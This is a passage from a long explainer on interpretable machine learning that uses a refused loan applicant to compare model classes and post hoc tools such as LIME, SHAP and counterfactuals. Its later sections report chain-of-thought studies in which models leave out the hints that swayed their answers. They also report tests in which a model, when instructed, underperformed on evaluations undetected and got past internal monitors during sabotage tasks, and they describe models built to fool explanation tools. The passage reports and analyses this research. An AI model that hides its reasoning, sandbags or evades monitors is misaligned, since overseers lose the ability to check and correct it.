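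That conclusion seems too strong, since *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) also shows that a program can remove the unnecessary conditions in negligible time. The program drops one condition from the path and checks whether a person who meets the remaining conditions could still reach the opposite outcome. If not, the condition was unnecessary. Dropping income from the applicant's path leaves two missed payments, and nobody with two missed payments reaches "lend". The bank can therefore tell her that her missed payments alone were enough for a refusal. To get the loan, she would have needed one fewer missed payment and either an income of 4,000 or a debt ratio of 35% or less.

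A rule list contains the same sort of conditions in a fixed order: refuse if there are two or more missed payments; otherwise lend if income is at least 4,000; otherwise refuse if the debt ratio is above 35%; otherwise lend. The first rule settles the applicant's case, so her explanation is one line long. When the fortieth rule in a longer list decides a case, the full explanation includes that the first thirty-nine did not apply. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* notes that nobody can work out the result in their head when there are a very large number of rules, even if each rule is simple.

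### Nearest neighbours

With a nearest-neighbour model, the bank keeps its past loans instead of fitting a formula to them. It finds the borrowers most like the applicant, say the nearest three, and predicts that the applicant will do what most of them did. To measure likeness, it takes the difference on each feature, squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root. The table below shows the distance with income in thousands and then in hundreds, with debt ratio in tens of percentage points both times.

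| Past borrower | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Outcome | Distance (thousands) | Distance (hundreds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | 42% | 2 | defaulted | 0.28 | 2.01 |
| B | 2,800 | 38% | 2 | defaulted | 0.28 | 2.01 |
| C | 3,000 | 35% | 1 | repaid | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| D | 3,000 | 48% | 1 | repaid | 1.28 | 1.28 |

With income in thousands, the applicant's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C. Two of them defaulted, so the bank refuses her the loan. With income in hundreds, C and D are the closest, two of the nearest three repaid, and she gets the loan. An explanation of the form "people like you tended to default" is accurate in both cases, but it leaves out the choice of units, which determined the decision.

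This kind of explanation has some appeal because people often argue from similar cases, but it doesn't tell her which facts counted or what to change. The bank can't easily work out what she should change, either. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) shows that, under assumptions most computer scientists accept, the time needed to find the smallest helpful change must grow exponentially with the number of neighbours consulted. This may not be an obstacle with three neighbours, but it could be with fifty.

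The ICO counts nearest neighbours among the interpretable techniques, with the fair reservation that the explanation is convincing only when there are few features. With three features, a loan applicant can look at the nearest borrower and agree that they are alike. But with 200, the nearest borrower may differ from her in dozens of ways that count as small under the bank's measure of similarity.

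### One curve per feature

The points card assumes that each extra percentage point of debt does the same harm. A generalised additive model (GAM) drops that assumption and keeps the adding up. Seet and colleagues give the form:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is the starting value, each x is a feature, and each f is a curve learned in training. A points card is the special case in which the curves are straight lines or steps.

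Suppose the bank's curves give +27 for an income of 3,000, −12 for a debt ratio of 40% and −28 for two missed payments. The applicant scores 50 + 27 − 12 − 28 = 37 against a pass mark of 50. If the debt curve is at zero for any ratio up to 30%, paying off debt could add at most 12 points and bring her to 49, so no debt ratio would have got her the loan. If the missed-payments curve gives −8 for one missed payment, one fewer would have brought her to 57. The bank can still explain the score exactly, but it needs a chart for each feature because a single number per feature can't describe the curves.

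Curves can't express combinations, so engineers sometimes add terms that depend on two features. A term might subtract 6 more points when a debt ratio above 35% occurs together with two missed payments. Her score would then be 31. Those 6 points belong to neither feature alone, so if the bank's letter has one line per feature, someone has to decide how to split them. Each term can be shown as a coloured grid, which is manageable for a few terms. With 20 features and a term for every pair, the officer would have 190 grids to look at.

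The explainable boosting machine is a widely used GAM of this kind that includes only selected pairs. Training cycles through the features many times, and at each step fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining error using only one feature. The result can contain thousands of trees, but all the trees for income depend on income alone, so a program can add them into a single step-shaped curve, and the bank never has to look at the trees again. Training then adds grids for the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. Seet and colleagues describe a neural counterpart, the neural additive model, in which a small neural network computes each curve. Nobody needs to understand the networks' weights, because a plot of each network's output against its one feature shows everything it does.

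### Random forests and boosted trees

If each tree can use any feature, the trees can no longer be combined into one curve per feature. A random forest trains many trees on different random parts of the data and averages their outputs or takes a vote. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, and the model adds up all their outputs.

With 500 trees that each apply up to 10 conditions in a row, a single decision involves up to 5,000 conditions. Each is simple, such as "income below 3,400", but an officer who spent five seconds on each would need about seven hours for one applicant and would end up with 500 small numbers or votes that nearly cancel out.

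The 5,000 conditions can be shortened without losing exactness, because many of them concern the same feature and only the tightest limits on it matter. If some trees test whether income is below 3,400, others whether it is below 3,015 and others whether it is above 2,980, any income between 2,980 and 3,015 gives the same results in all of them. For 20 numerical features, the list therefore reduces to at most 40 limits, and everyone within them gets exactly the applicant's score. But like the neural network's exact formula, the shorter list applies only to people almost identical to the applicant.

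Boosted trees can take account of the rest of the file, which the points card can't do, and this makes the leading reason harder to pin down. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the delinquency accounted for the largest part of the gap in scores. Compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more similar, and who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use came first. The file and the model were the same both times. A points card leaves the choice of comparison open too, but there anyone can redo the subtraction for a different comparison. With boosted trees, a feature's share also depends on the values of the others, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing up the joint effects. (SHAP, a tool that belongs with after-the-fact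 explanations, contains one such rule.)

How hard a boosted tree model is to interpret depends on its settings. If every tree has only one split, the trees for each feature add up to a single curve, and the model is a GAM.

### Neural networks, pretrained models and language models

The 20-coefficient formula explains the bank's neural network exactly, but only until a hidden unit switches on or off. The network does badly on all three of Lipton's tests: nobody can simulate it in a reasonable time, most of its hidden units have no meaning, and there is no proof in advance that training will work on a new problem.

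Pretrained models for tables, of which TabPFN is the best known, are neural networks that their makers train once on millions of artificial tables. In basic use, the bank doesn't train the model further. It feeds in its past loans together with the new application, and the network outputs a prediction. As with nearest neighbours, the result depends directly on other people's records, but the network determines which records matter and how. A full explanation of the refusal would have to cover the network's parameters and every loan in the table, but the bank can say little beyond what each column means.

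A large language model could receive the file as text. Anyone can read this input, which helps decomposability, but the list of features is no longer fixed. The input includes the phrasing of a loan officer's note as well as the income figure, though the bank may not have meant the phrasing to count. The exact explanation would be the whole calculation, which nobody can follow, and circuit tracing recovers only part of it for some outputs.

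### The classes side by side

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods and assigned each a main strength from Lipton's list. They put trees under simulatability, linear models and explainable boosting machines under decomposability, and nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency. They didn't try to rank the classes by interpretability, since they saw no objective way to compare such different models. The table below is a judgment about typical cases.

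| Model class | Exact explanation of one refusal | Where it stops being usable | Can a person simulate it? | Do the parts have a meaning? | Is training understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score, logistic regression | Points per feature | Many or overlapping features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree, rule list | Conditions on the path, after trimming | Long paths; for the whole model, many leaves | Yes, if small | Yes | Mostly |
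| Nearest neighbours | The similar past borrowers | Many features, so that "similar" is unclear | Only with few records | Features yes, distance less so | Yes (it only stores records) |
| GAM, explainable boosting machine | One reading per curve or grid | Many pair terms | With the charts to hand | Yes | Mostly |
| Random forest, boosted trees | Up to 5,000 conditions, or limits around the case | Almost at once | No | Each condition yes, the total no | Mostly |
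| Neural network | A formula valid near the case | When a unit switches | No | Features yes, units rarely | No |
| Pretrained model for tables | The whole calculation, past loans included | At once | No | Features yes, units rarely | No |
| Large language model | The whole calculation | At once | No | Words yes, units rarely | No |

Poretschkin and Naeven grade models on five levels, according to how far data, rather than people, determine the route from input to output. Hard-coded rules are at level 0, logistic regression at 1, trees at 3, and deep networks and language models at 4. These levels don't correspond to how readable the models are. Nearest neighbours and certain support vector machines (models that draw a boundary between two groups in a space of very many dimensions) are at the same level, yet the ICO lists the first as interpretable and the second as a black box. Poretschkin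 and Naeven also built two credit scorecards, one with brackets set by hand and one with brackets set by a tree-learning program. The scorecards are two levels apart but nearly identical in places, and an applicant could read either.

### A linear score with 500 correlated features

Even a linear model, which is at the top of the table, can have too many inputs for a short explanation. Suppose the bank keeps the form of its points card but extends it to 500 lines. The arithmetic is still exact, but if the applicant falls 10 points short and no single line takes away more than 0.2, a letter listing the four biggest factors accounts for at most 0.8 of the 10. The other 496 lines account for at least 9.2, so no short list would be faithful.

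Correlated features cause a different problem. Say two of the features are missed payments in the last 12 months and missed payments in the last 24. For most borrowers the two numbers are the same. Training might give them −10 and 0 points per missed payment, or −5 and −5, or even +5 and −15. If both of the applicant's missed payments are recent, each version takes 20 points off her score, but the letters would differ. The third version's letter would show 10 points added for missed payments in the last 12 months, as if they had helped her, and 30 points subtracted for missed payments in the last 24. If two features are exact duplicates, no single set of weights is best, so the model also loses the guarantee that let it pass Lipton's third test.

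Isolating what each feature adds doesn't help much here. Sudjianto and Burakov define a feature's conditional evidence as how much it shifts the odds of default once the rest of the file is known. If two features record the same missed payments, each adds nothing given the other, so both score zero even though missed payments matter a great deal. Lipton gives a related example in which vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems.

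A linear form alone doesn't make a model readable, so credit modellers deliberately keep their models small by pruning features. Poretschkin and Naeven's automated procedure, for example, removes any feature that the others predict too well.

### A tree with thousands of leaves

A tree with 12 successive questions can have 4,096 endpoints, or leaves. An applicant can read her own path in a minute, since it has at most 12 conditions, perhaps fewer after trimming. But a supervisor who wants to know how the bank treats borrowers in general has up to 4,096 paths to read. Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one output, and suggests that simulatability may be two properties.

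Even her own explanation rests on less evidence than it appears to. If the bank trained the tree on 10,000 past loans, the average leaf holds between two and three of them. Her 12 conditions may be exact, yet lead to "refuse" only because two past borrowers who met them defaulted.

A very small neural network is easier to follow than this. Take a network with one hidden unit, the same unit that appeared in the auditor's example:

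score = 50 − 4 × max(0, 2 × missed payments + 0.1 × debt ratio − 5)

The applicant's score is 50 − 4 × 3 = 38, which a loan officer could work out without a calculator, yet the model that produces it is a neural network by any definition. Lipton argues more generally that large linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees can all be less transparent than a compact network.

### A simple model on features that nobody can read

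Even a small model can be hard to interpret. *Interpretability in ML*, a forum post, describes a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits from 784 raw pixel values and reaches an answer after only three checks. Anyone can follow it by hand, but the author couldn't see why training had picked those particular pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats any model a person can simulate as one whose parts also make sense, but a person can simulate this tree even though its parts don't seem to make sense.

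The same thing happens in credit when a neural network makes the features. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trains a network, converts its internal activity into a dictionary of new features, and uses a weighted sum of those features as the final prediction. To interpret each feature, a program looks for a simple rule that describes the cases that activate it most. On a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, an average decision involves 19 active features, each with a rule of about three conditions, or some 55 conditions in total. Accuracy is about the same as with ordinary logistic regression.

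Elhadri and colleagues call their model fully interpretable. Its weighted sum is interpretable, but the feature labels are less reliable. On an income dataset, one feature is labelled "aged 20 or under and working no more than 24 hours a week", but this describes only 43% of the people who strongly activate the feature. The program finds no rule for some features, but the model still uses them. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are produced after the fact and can be incomplete. A bank that printed such a label in a letter would be giving the applicant a guess about what the feature measures.

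More generally, a linear last step does not make a model interpretable. In the bank's 12,301-parameter network, the final score is a weighted sum of 100 numbers from the second hidden layer, so one could truthfully describe the network as a linear model with 100 features. If a linear last step were enough, every network of this kind would count as interpretable.

Banks have practical reasons to use hard-to-interpret features in a readable model. The ICO found that some banks and insurers run black-box "challenger" models alongside the readable models they use for customers, partly to discover useful combinations of features. Its guidance allows this, but the organisation must record what each engineered feature represents and why it is reasonable evidence. Without that record, a scorecard could subtract 20 points from the applicant's score for belonging to "segment 14". She could check the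 subtraction, but neither she nor the loan officer would know what had put her in segment 14 or how she could leave it.

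## Explanations produced after the decision

A bank that uses a neural network or boosted trees still has to give the applicant some explanation. After the model has produced its score, the bank can run a separate program to generate what specialists call a post hoc explanation. Most of these programs alter the applicant's file, run the model again and record how the score changes. They do not read the model's parameters, so they work on almost any class of model, including one that the bank rents from a supplier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which UK financial firms named feature-importance measures and SHAP, one of the programs described below, as the techniques they used most.

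### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small, readable model to the black box's behaviour around one case. For the refused applicant it works like this:

1. The program makes many altered copies of her file, with a slightly higher income in one and a missed payment fewer in another.
2. The bank's model scores every copy.
3. The program gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to her real file.
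4. It fits a weighted sum of the features to the scores, so that errors on the closest copies count most.
5. It reports the coefficients of that sum as the explanation.

In symbols, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the bank's model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. There is usually also a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the weights a little differently, as if they belonged to the risk factors that leave the output much as it was. They belong to the copies, and somebody has to decide how quickly they fall off with distance.

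That decision can change the explanation. Take the one-unit network again:

score = 50 − 4 × max(0, 2 × missed payments + 0.1 × debt ratio − 5)

At a debt ratio of 40%, the model gives scores of 50, 46, 38, 30 and 22 for zero to four missed payments. The applicant has missed two, so she scores 38. If only the copies with one, two or three missed payments carry any weight, LIME estimates that each missed payment lowers her score by 8 points. If all five copies carry equal weight, it estimates 7.2. A clean record would raise her score by 12 points, but the two estimates imply increases of 16 and 14.4.

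A LIME coefficient is also a slope, so it has to be converted into the feature's share of the output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) uses the standard conversion, which multiplies the slope by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the applicant has two missed payments and the average borrower has half of one, a slope of −8 gives her missed payments a share of −8 × 1.5 = −12.

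### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the gap between the applicant's output and a baseline, and divides that gap among the features. The rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to split a team's winnings among its players. Each player gets the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. For feature i out of n features, the share is

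φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values, so the right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i also takes the applicant's value. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which those in S, and no others, come before i.

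In this example, a bank could use either of two models to score an applicant's risk. Both start everyone at 30 points, and the bank refuses anyone above 35. Factor A is a debt ratio above 35%, and factor B is two or more missed payments. The applicant has both. The joint model adds 20 points when both factors are present and nothing otherwise. The separate model adds 10 points for each factor.

| Factors present | Risk in the joint model | Risk in the separate model |
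|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| A only | 30 | 40 |
| B only | 30 | 40 |
| A and B | 50 | 50 |

The baseline is a person with neither factor. In the joint model, whichever factor is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 20, so each factor's average over the two orders is 10. In the separate model, each factor contributes 10 in either order, so its average is also 10.

The bank would therefore send the same letter under both models. But suppose the applicant pays off enough debt to remove factor A. Her risk falls from 50 points to 30 under the joint model, and she gets the loan. Under the separate model it falls only to 40, and the bank refuses her again.

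The shares can even be wrong about whether removing a factor would raise or lower her risk. An unusual model might add 30 points for either factor alone but only 20 for both together. Each factor's share would still be 10 points, yet removing one factor would raise her risk from 50 to 60.

Changing the baseline only changes which models get the same SHAP shares. In practice, SHAP usually averages over a sample of real people. Suppose that half of them have A and half have B, independently. Each factor's share is then 7.5 points in the joint model and 5 in the separate one, so the shares distinguish the two. But the joint model now gets the same shares as a model in which each factor separately adds 15 points, even though removing one factor cuts the risk by 20 points in the joint model and by 15 in the other.

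These problems don't arise for a points card, or any other model that adds up one term per feature, because SHAP then returns the model's own terms, measured from the baseline. Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computation, because the model has to score every possible group of features, so programs normally use a random sample of groups.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the file closest to the applicant's that the model would accept. The program needs a measure of distance between files. It tries small changes first, alone and in combination, then larger ones until the decision flips. With a neural network, it can save time by changing the file in the direction that improves the score fastest.

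This method does distinguish between the two models above. Under the joint model, it finds two answers, either a debt ratio of 35% or less or at most one missed payment. Under the separate model, it finds only the combination of both changes. The bank can also check the answer by scoring the changed file. A counterfactual is therefore the easiest after-the-fact explanation to get right, because the only claim is that one particular file, which is not hers, would have passed.

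The claim is narrow, though. If a debt ratio of 35% would have been enough, 25% might not be, because a black-box score need not rise steadily as the ratio falls. When several different changes would have reversed the decision, the bank chooses which to print. The search stops as soon as the decision flips, so the altered application it returns usually only just passes. If the applicant spends a year getting to 35% and the bank retrains its model in the meantime, the new model may well narrowly reject her.

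### Saliency maps and randomised networks

In an image, the features are pixels, and a list of their shares would run to thousands of lines. A saliency map shows the shares as a picture instead, with bright spots where the pixels mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. One use is to check whether a network that detects disease in X-rays relies on a watermark, an example from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

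In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image networks, replaced the parameters with random numbers layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Randomising the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained the network should change a great deal. The plain gradient's map did, but some popular alternatives produced maps that looked much as before. Apparently these maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, which a viewer would probably have found convincing.

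Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the parameters somehow. On three image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that every method they tried, including the plain gradient, was about as accurate as random guessing when used to predict how the output would respond to changes in a pixel. They treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is a harsh test for methods that people use to look at regions.

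### Tools that disagree

Different tools often name different features as the reason for the same output, which Selbæk and Hammer describe as routine. In the joint model, this can happen without anyone making an error. Suppose LIME uses the applicant's file and copies of it with one factor removed at a time. Removing either factor cuts the risk by 20, so LIME reports 20 for each, while SHAP reports 10 for each. If LIME also uses a copy with neither factor, weighted equally with the others, it reports 10 for each as well.

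The 20 correctly describes what happens if she changes one factor, but if she changes both, the risk falls by 20 in total, not 40. The 10 is correct as each factor's share of the gap between her risk and that of a person with neither factor. A letter that gave either number without explaining what it measures would mislead her, and a bank with both programs could pick whichever number suited it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work from 2022 arguing that for this reason such tools don't help when the firm and the customer are in dispute.

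### Models built to deceive the tools

Besides choosing among explanation tools, a dishonest bank could build a model that deceives them. LIME and SHAP both rely on altered copies of real files, and many of those copies describe impossible people, such as someone with no missed payments whose last missed payment was four months ago. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can exploit this. They trained a program to tell such copies from real files, so that their model could decide real cases on a feature such as race and apply a harmless rule to the copies. Because the tools mostly tested the harmless rule, they often failed to identify the feature that decided the real cases.

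Unrealistic copies can distort an explanation even when nobody intends to deceive. Selbæk and Hammer generated artificial data with strongly correlated features and drew partial dependence curves, which show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies and the others keep their values from the data. This method also creates unrealistic copies. Added together, the curves reproduced about 90% of the variation in the outputs of two tree-based models, but only 54% for a neural network and 62% for a support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, but haven't tested, that the smoother models return inflated values for combinations of features absent from their training data.

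The obvious fix is to let SHAP use only realistic combinations, but a feature that the model ignores can then get a large share, as Bilodeau and colleagues note from earlier work. If people in one district tend to have low incomes, the district predicts the score even when the model never uses it. A customer could read the district's large share as proof of discrimination. For tree-based models, Selbæk and Hammer found practically no difference between how well the usual version of SHAP and one that tries to respect correlations described the model. The fix may therefore often make little difference, at least for tree-based models that aren't designed to deceive.

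### What an attribution can't establish

The two-factor example is a simple case of a general result. Bilodeau and colleagues consider all attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the shares add up to the gap between the output for this case and the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, in a model that adds up one term per feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's term. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up gradients along the path from a baseline to the case.

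With a single feature, completeness alone causes the problem. Suppose a model uses only income and gives the applicant 38 points and the average borrower 45. Her income's share has to be 38 − 45 = −7, whether her score would rise, fall or stay the same if she earned another 100 a month.

The proof for many features extends this idea. Pick any behaviour of the model near the applicant and any share for the feature. If the class of models is flexible enough, which holds for reasonably large neural networks, some model in it has both, because one can bend the model elsewhere until the share comes out as required. Two models that respond to a pay rise in opposite ways can thus give her income the same share. It follows that any test which uses only the attribution to work out how the model responds satisfies

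specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that the test reports no such behaviour when it is absent. Each is calculated for the model on which it is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The worst case over all possible networks may never come up in a bank, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approvals. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. For each feature they tested, they asked whether raising it would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. They got the true answers by running the network on 20 altered copies of the case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients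 and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but there was no way to tell beforehand when they would.

It seems right that SHAP was never meant to answer those questions and that its shares divide the gap correctly. But an applicant who reads that her debt ratio contributed 10 points will naturally conclude that lowering it would help her, and may think she knows by how much. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials in which researchers made the same kind of inference, concluding from shares near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect.

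Their own remedy is to run the model many times with varied inputs and see how the output changes. If changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting this, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one feature. For the bank's network of 12,301 parameters, 20,000 runs take about 242 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in less than a second. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method wouldn't work for all the pixels in a photograph. But a loan applicant who wants to know how a lower debt ratio would affect her result doesn't need an attribution, because the bank can rerun the model with that ratio.

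### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Work from 2026 seems more favorable to SHAP at first. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's outputs from it, and Selbæk and Hammer measured how well this works. They computed SHAP values for many cases and averaged them into one curve per feature. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read a value off each curve and added the values up, fitting only the overall level. They did the same with LIME, on 13 real datasets and four classes of black box.

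The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, and the LIME curves 54%. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve, the figures rose to 82% and 76%, so most of the gap between the two methods came from coefficients that LIME's penalty had shrunk. As a control, they shuffled the values along each curve. The shuffled SHAP curves did worse than always predicting the average, which is good evidence that the originals carried information about the model.

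This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. Selbæk and Hammer pooled the explanations for many people to describe the model's general behaviour, and a supervisor could do the same. The theorem applies to the explanation of a single case, and the applicant has only that one row of numbers. The ranking of the tools also depends on the question. SHAP was better at describing the whole model, but LIME was sometimes better at predicting the effect of a small change to one case.

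Most of what these explanations omit is interactions between factors. In the joint model, if each factor occurs independently in half of the people, the best account with one effect per factor captures two-thirds of the variation in risk. No improvement to LIME or SHAP can recover the other third as long as the explanation has one line per feature. Cynthia Rudin starts from this kind of gap when she argues for using a readable model in the first place.

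None of the 13 datasets is about credit. Selbæk and Hammer dropped a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns, once encoded, took only two values, which makes curves uninformative. They also tested several standard scores meant to measure the quality of an explanation, using an approach similar to the 2018 test with randomised networks. One score, called infidelity, did not detect when they had shuffled the explanation, and two that reward short, concentrated explanations rated the damaged version above the intact one. A good quality score may therefore be weak evidence that a bank's explanations are good.

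### Asking a language model for its reasons

If the bank's model is a language model, the bank can ask it why it refused the applicant. The model will produce a fluent answer, but this is only another output.

Addition is a good test of a model's explanations because the way people add is well known. Circuit tracing indicated that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. It probably learned that explanation from texts in which people explain addition, while training gave it a different method for adding.

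The school method proves that the answer is 95, so it justifies the output, but it doesn't explain how the model produced it. Similarly, a language model might write that it refused the applicant because of her two missed payments, and the bank might agree that these are reason enough, even though something else in the file led to the refusal.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a better candidate for an explanation than an account given afterwards, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. But the answer can also depend on things that are not in the text.

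Anthropic's researchers tested for this in 2025, using a design that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and repeats on other models. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switched to that option, the hint had influenced it, and the researchers then checked whether its reasoning text acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Models given further training that rewarded exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

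Young tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 questions, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often. The type of hint mattered more. The rate was 79.4% for hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer.

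These rates look much better than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 is in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Grading the same 10,276 texts in a different way raises the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Both studies support the conclusion that a hint often decides an answer without appearing in the reasoning, but nobody has a precise figure for how often.

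The applicant would probably never see the reasoning text. By a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompts asked the models to select exactly one option, so some of the gap may exist only because the final answers were short. Still, a loan officer's note that reads "I'd turn this one down" could influence the model and appear in its reasoning text but not in the letter to the applicant.

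*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to the whole test. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a text can mention a hint that had no influence. In the first case, the hint might draw the model's attention to an option, and the model might then find real grounds for that option and answer on those grounds. A text that gave the grounds would be incomplete but not false. The omission still matters to the applicant, though. If she would have got the loan without the officer's note, she was refused because of the note, however sound the grounds the model found afterwards.

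A model may write out long reasoning that it did not need to reach its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work from the same year in which researchers read models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning.

### Reasoning text in 2026

AI companies also read reasoning text to catch a model doing something it shouldn't. Researchers call a model monitorable if an overseer can detect such behaviour from what it writes. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a text can omit most of the causes of an answer and still include a sentence that reveals the misbehaviour.

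OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model's safety card, quoted by Gizmodo, calls the decrease "substantial".

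The evidence comes largely from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that it found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, it concludes that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading the chain of thought, a method it has worked to preserve.

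New model designs could further reduce the value of a model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so that a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until no readable reasoning is left.

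### What a model's own account is good for

Much of what models write is still useful to people. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind scored reasoning texts on legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored high on difficult tasks. The researchers say the scores measure how models behave by default and can't replace tests on models that are trying to evade oversight.

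High coverage means a person can check the answer, whether or not the text records how the model reached it. If a language model writes that the applicant's debt ratio is 40% and the bank's limit is 35%, a loan officer can look up both numbers and may find that the model misread the file. The bank also has good reason to investigate if the reasoning mentions the applicant's district, though it learns little if the district isn't mentioned.

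A model's written reasoning is probably most informative about its computation when the task is too long to do without writing things down. A loan file with 20 features is short enough that a model could decide before writing anything, so credit decisions are one of the weaker uses for such explanations.

To find out whether the officer's note affected the refusal, the bank can delete the note and run the file again, as the researchers did with hints. With a language model, one run of each version won't be enough. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, these models choose each word partly by a random draw, so the output can change even when the file stays the same.

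## Whether choosing an explainable model costs accuracy

A bank that scores applicants with a readable model doesn't need LIME, SHAP or any other after-the-fact tool, because the model's own arithmetic is the explanation. The usual objection is that a readable model may be less accurate. If a neural network predicts repayment better, a bank that uses a points card instead will make more bad loans and refuse more people who would have repaid.

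### The claimed trade-off

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict in prediction. To illustrate this, he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which he had helped to develop, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

Many people who build models still think that explainable models are less accurate. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that practitioners often hesitate to give up a black box's accuracy and prefer to construct explanations afterwards. In *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues chart the trade-off and imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but gives no reasons, and a physician who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision.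 They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. Among 1,000 patients, though, the tool would make 20 errors and the physician 150, so insisting on reasons would mean 130 more errors. The example compares a machine with a person, so it doesn't show whether an explainable model makes more errors than a black box. The paper later tells regulators that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict.

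Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, call the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy contentious. They say one side expects simpler models to be less accurate, while the other accepts this in theory but thinks the trade-off seldom appears in practice, largely because interpretability has no objective measure.

With unlimited data, the best neural network is at least as accurate as the best points card, because a network can reproduce any points card exactly. But a bank has limited data, and a flexible model may fit chance patterns in past loans that won't recur. Whether flexibility improves or reduces accuracy depends on the data, so people have to measure its effect.

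### Rudin's argument

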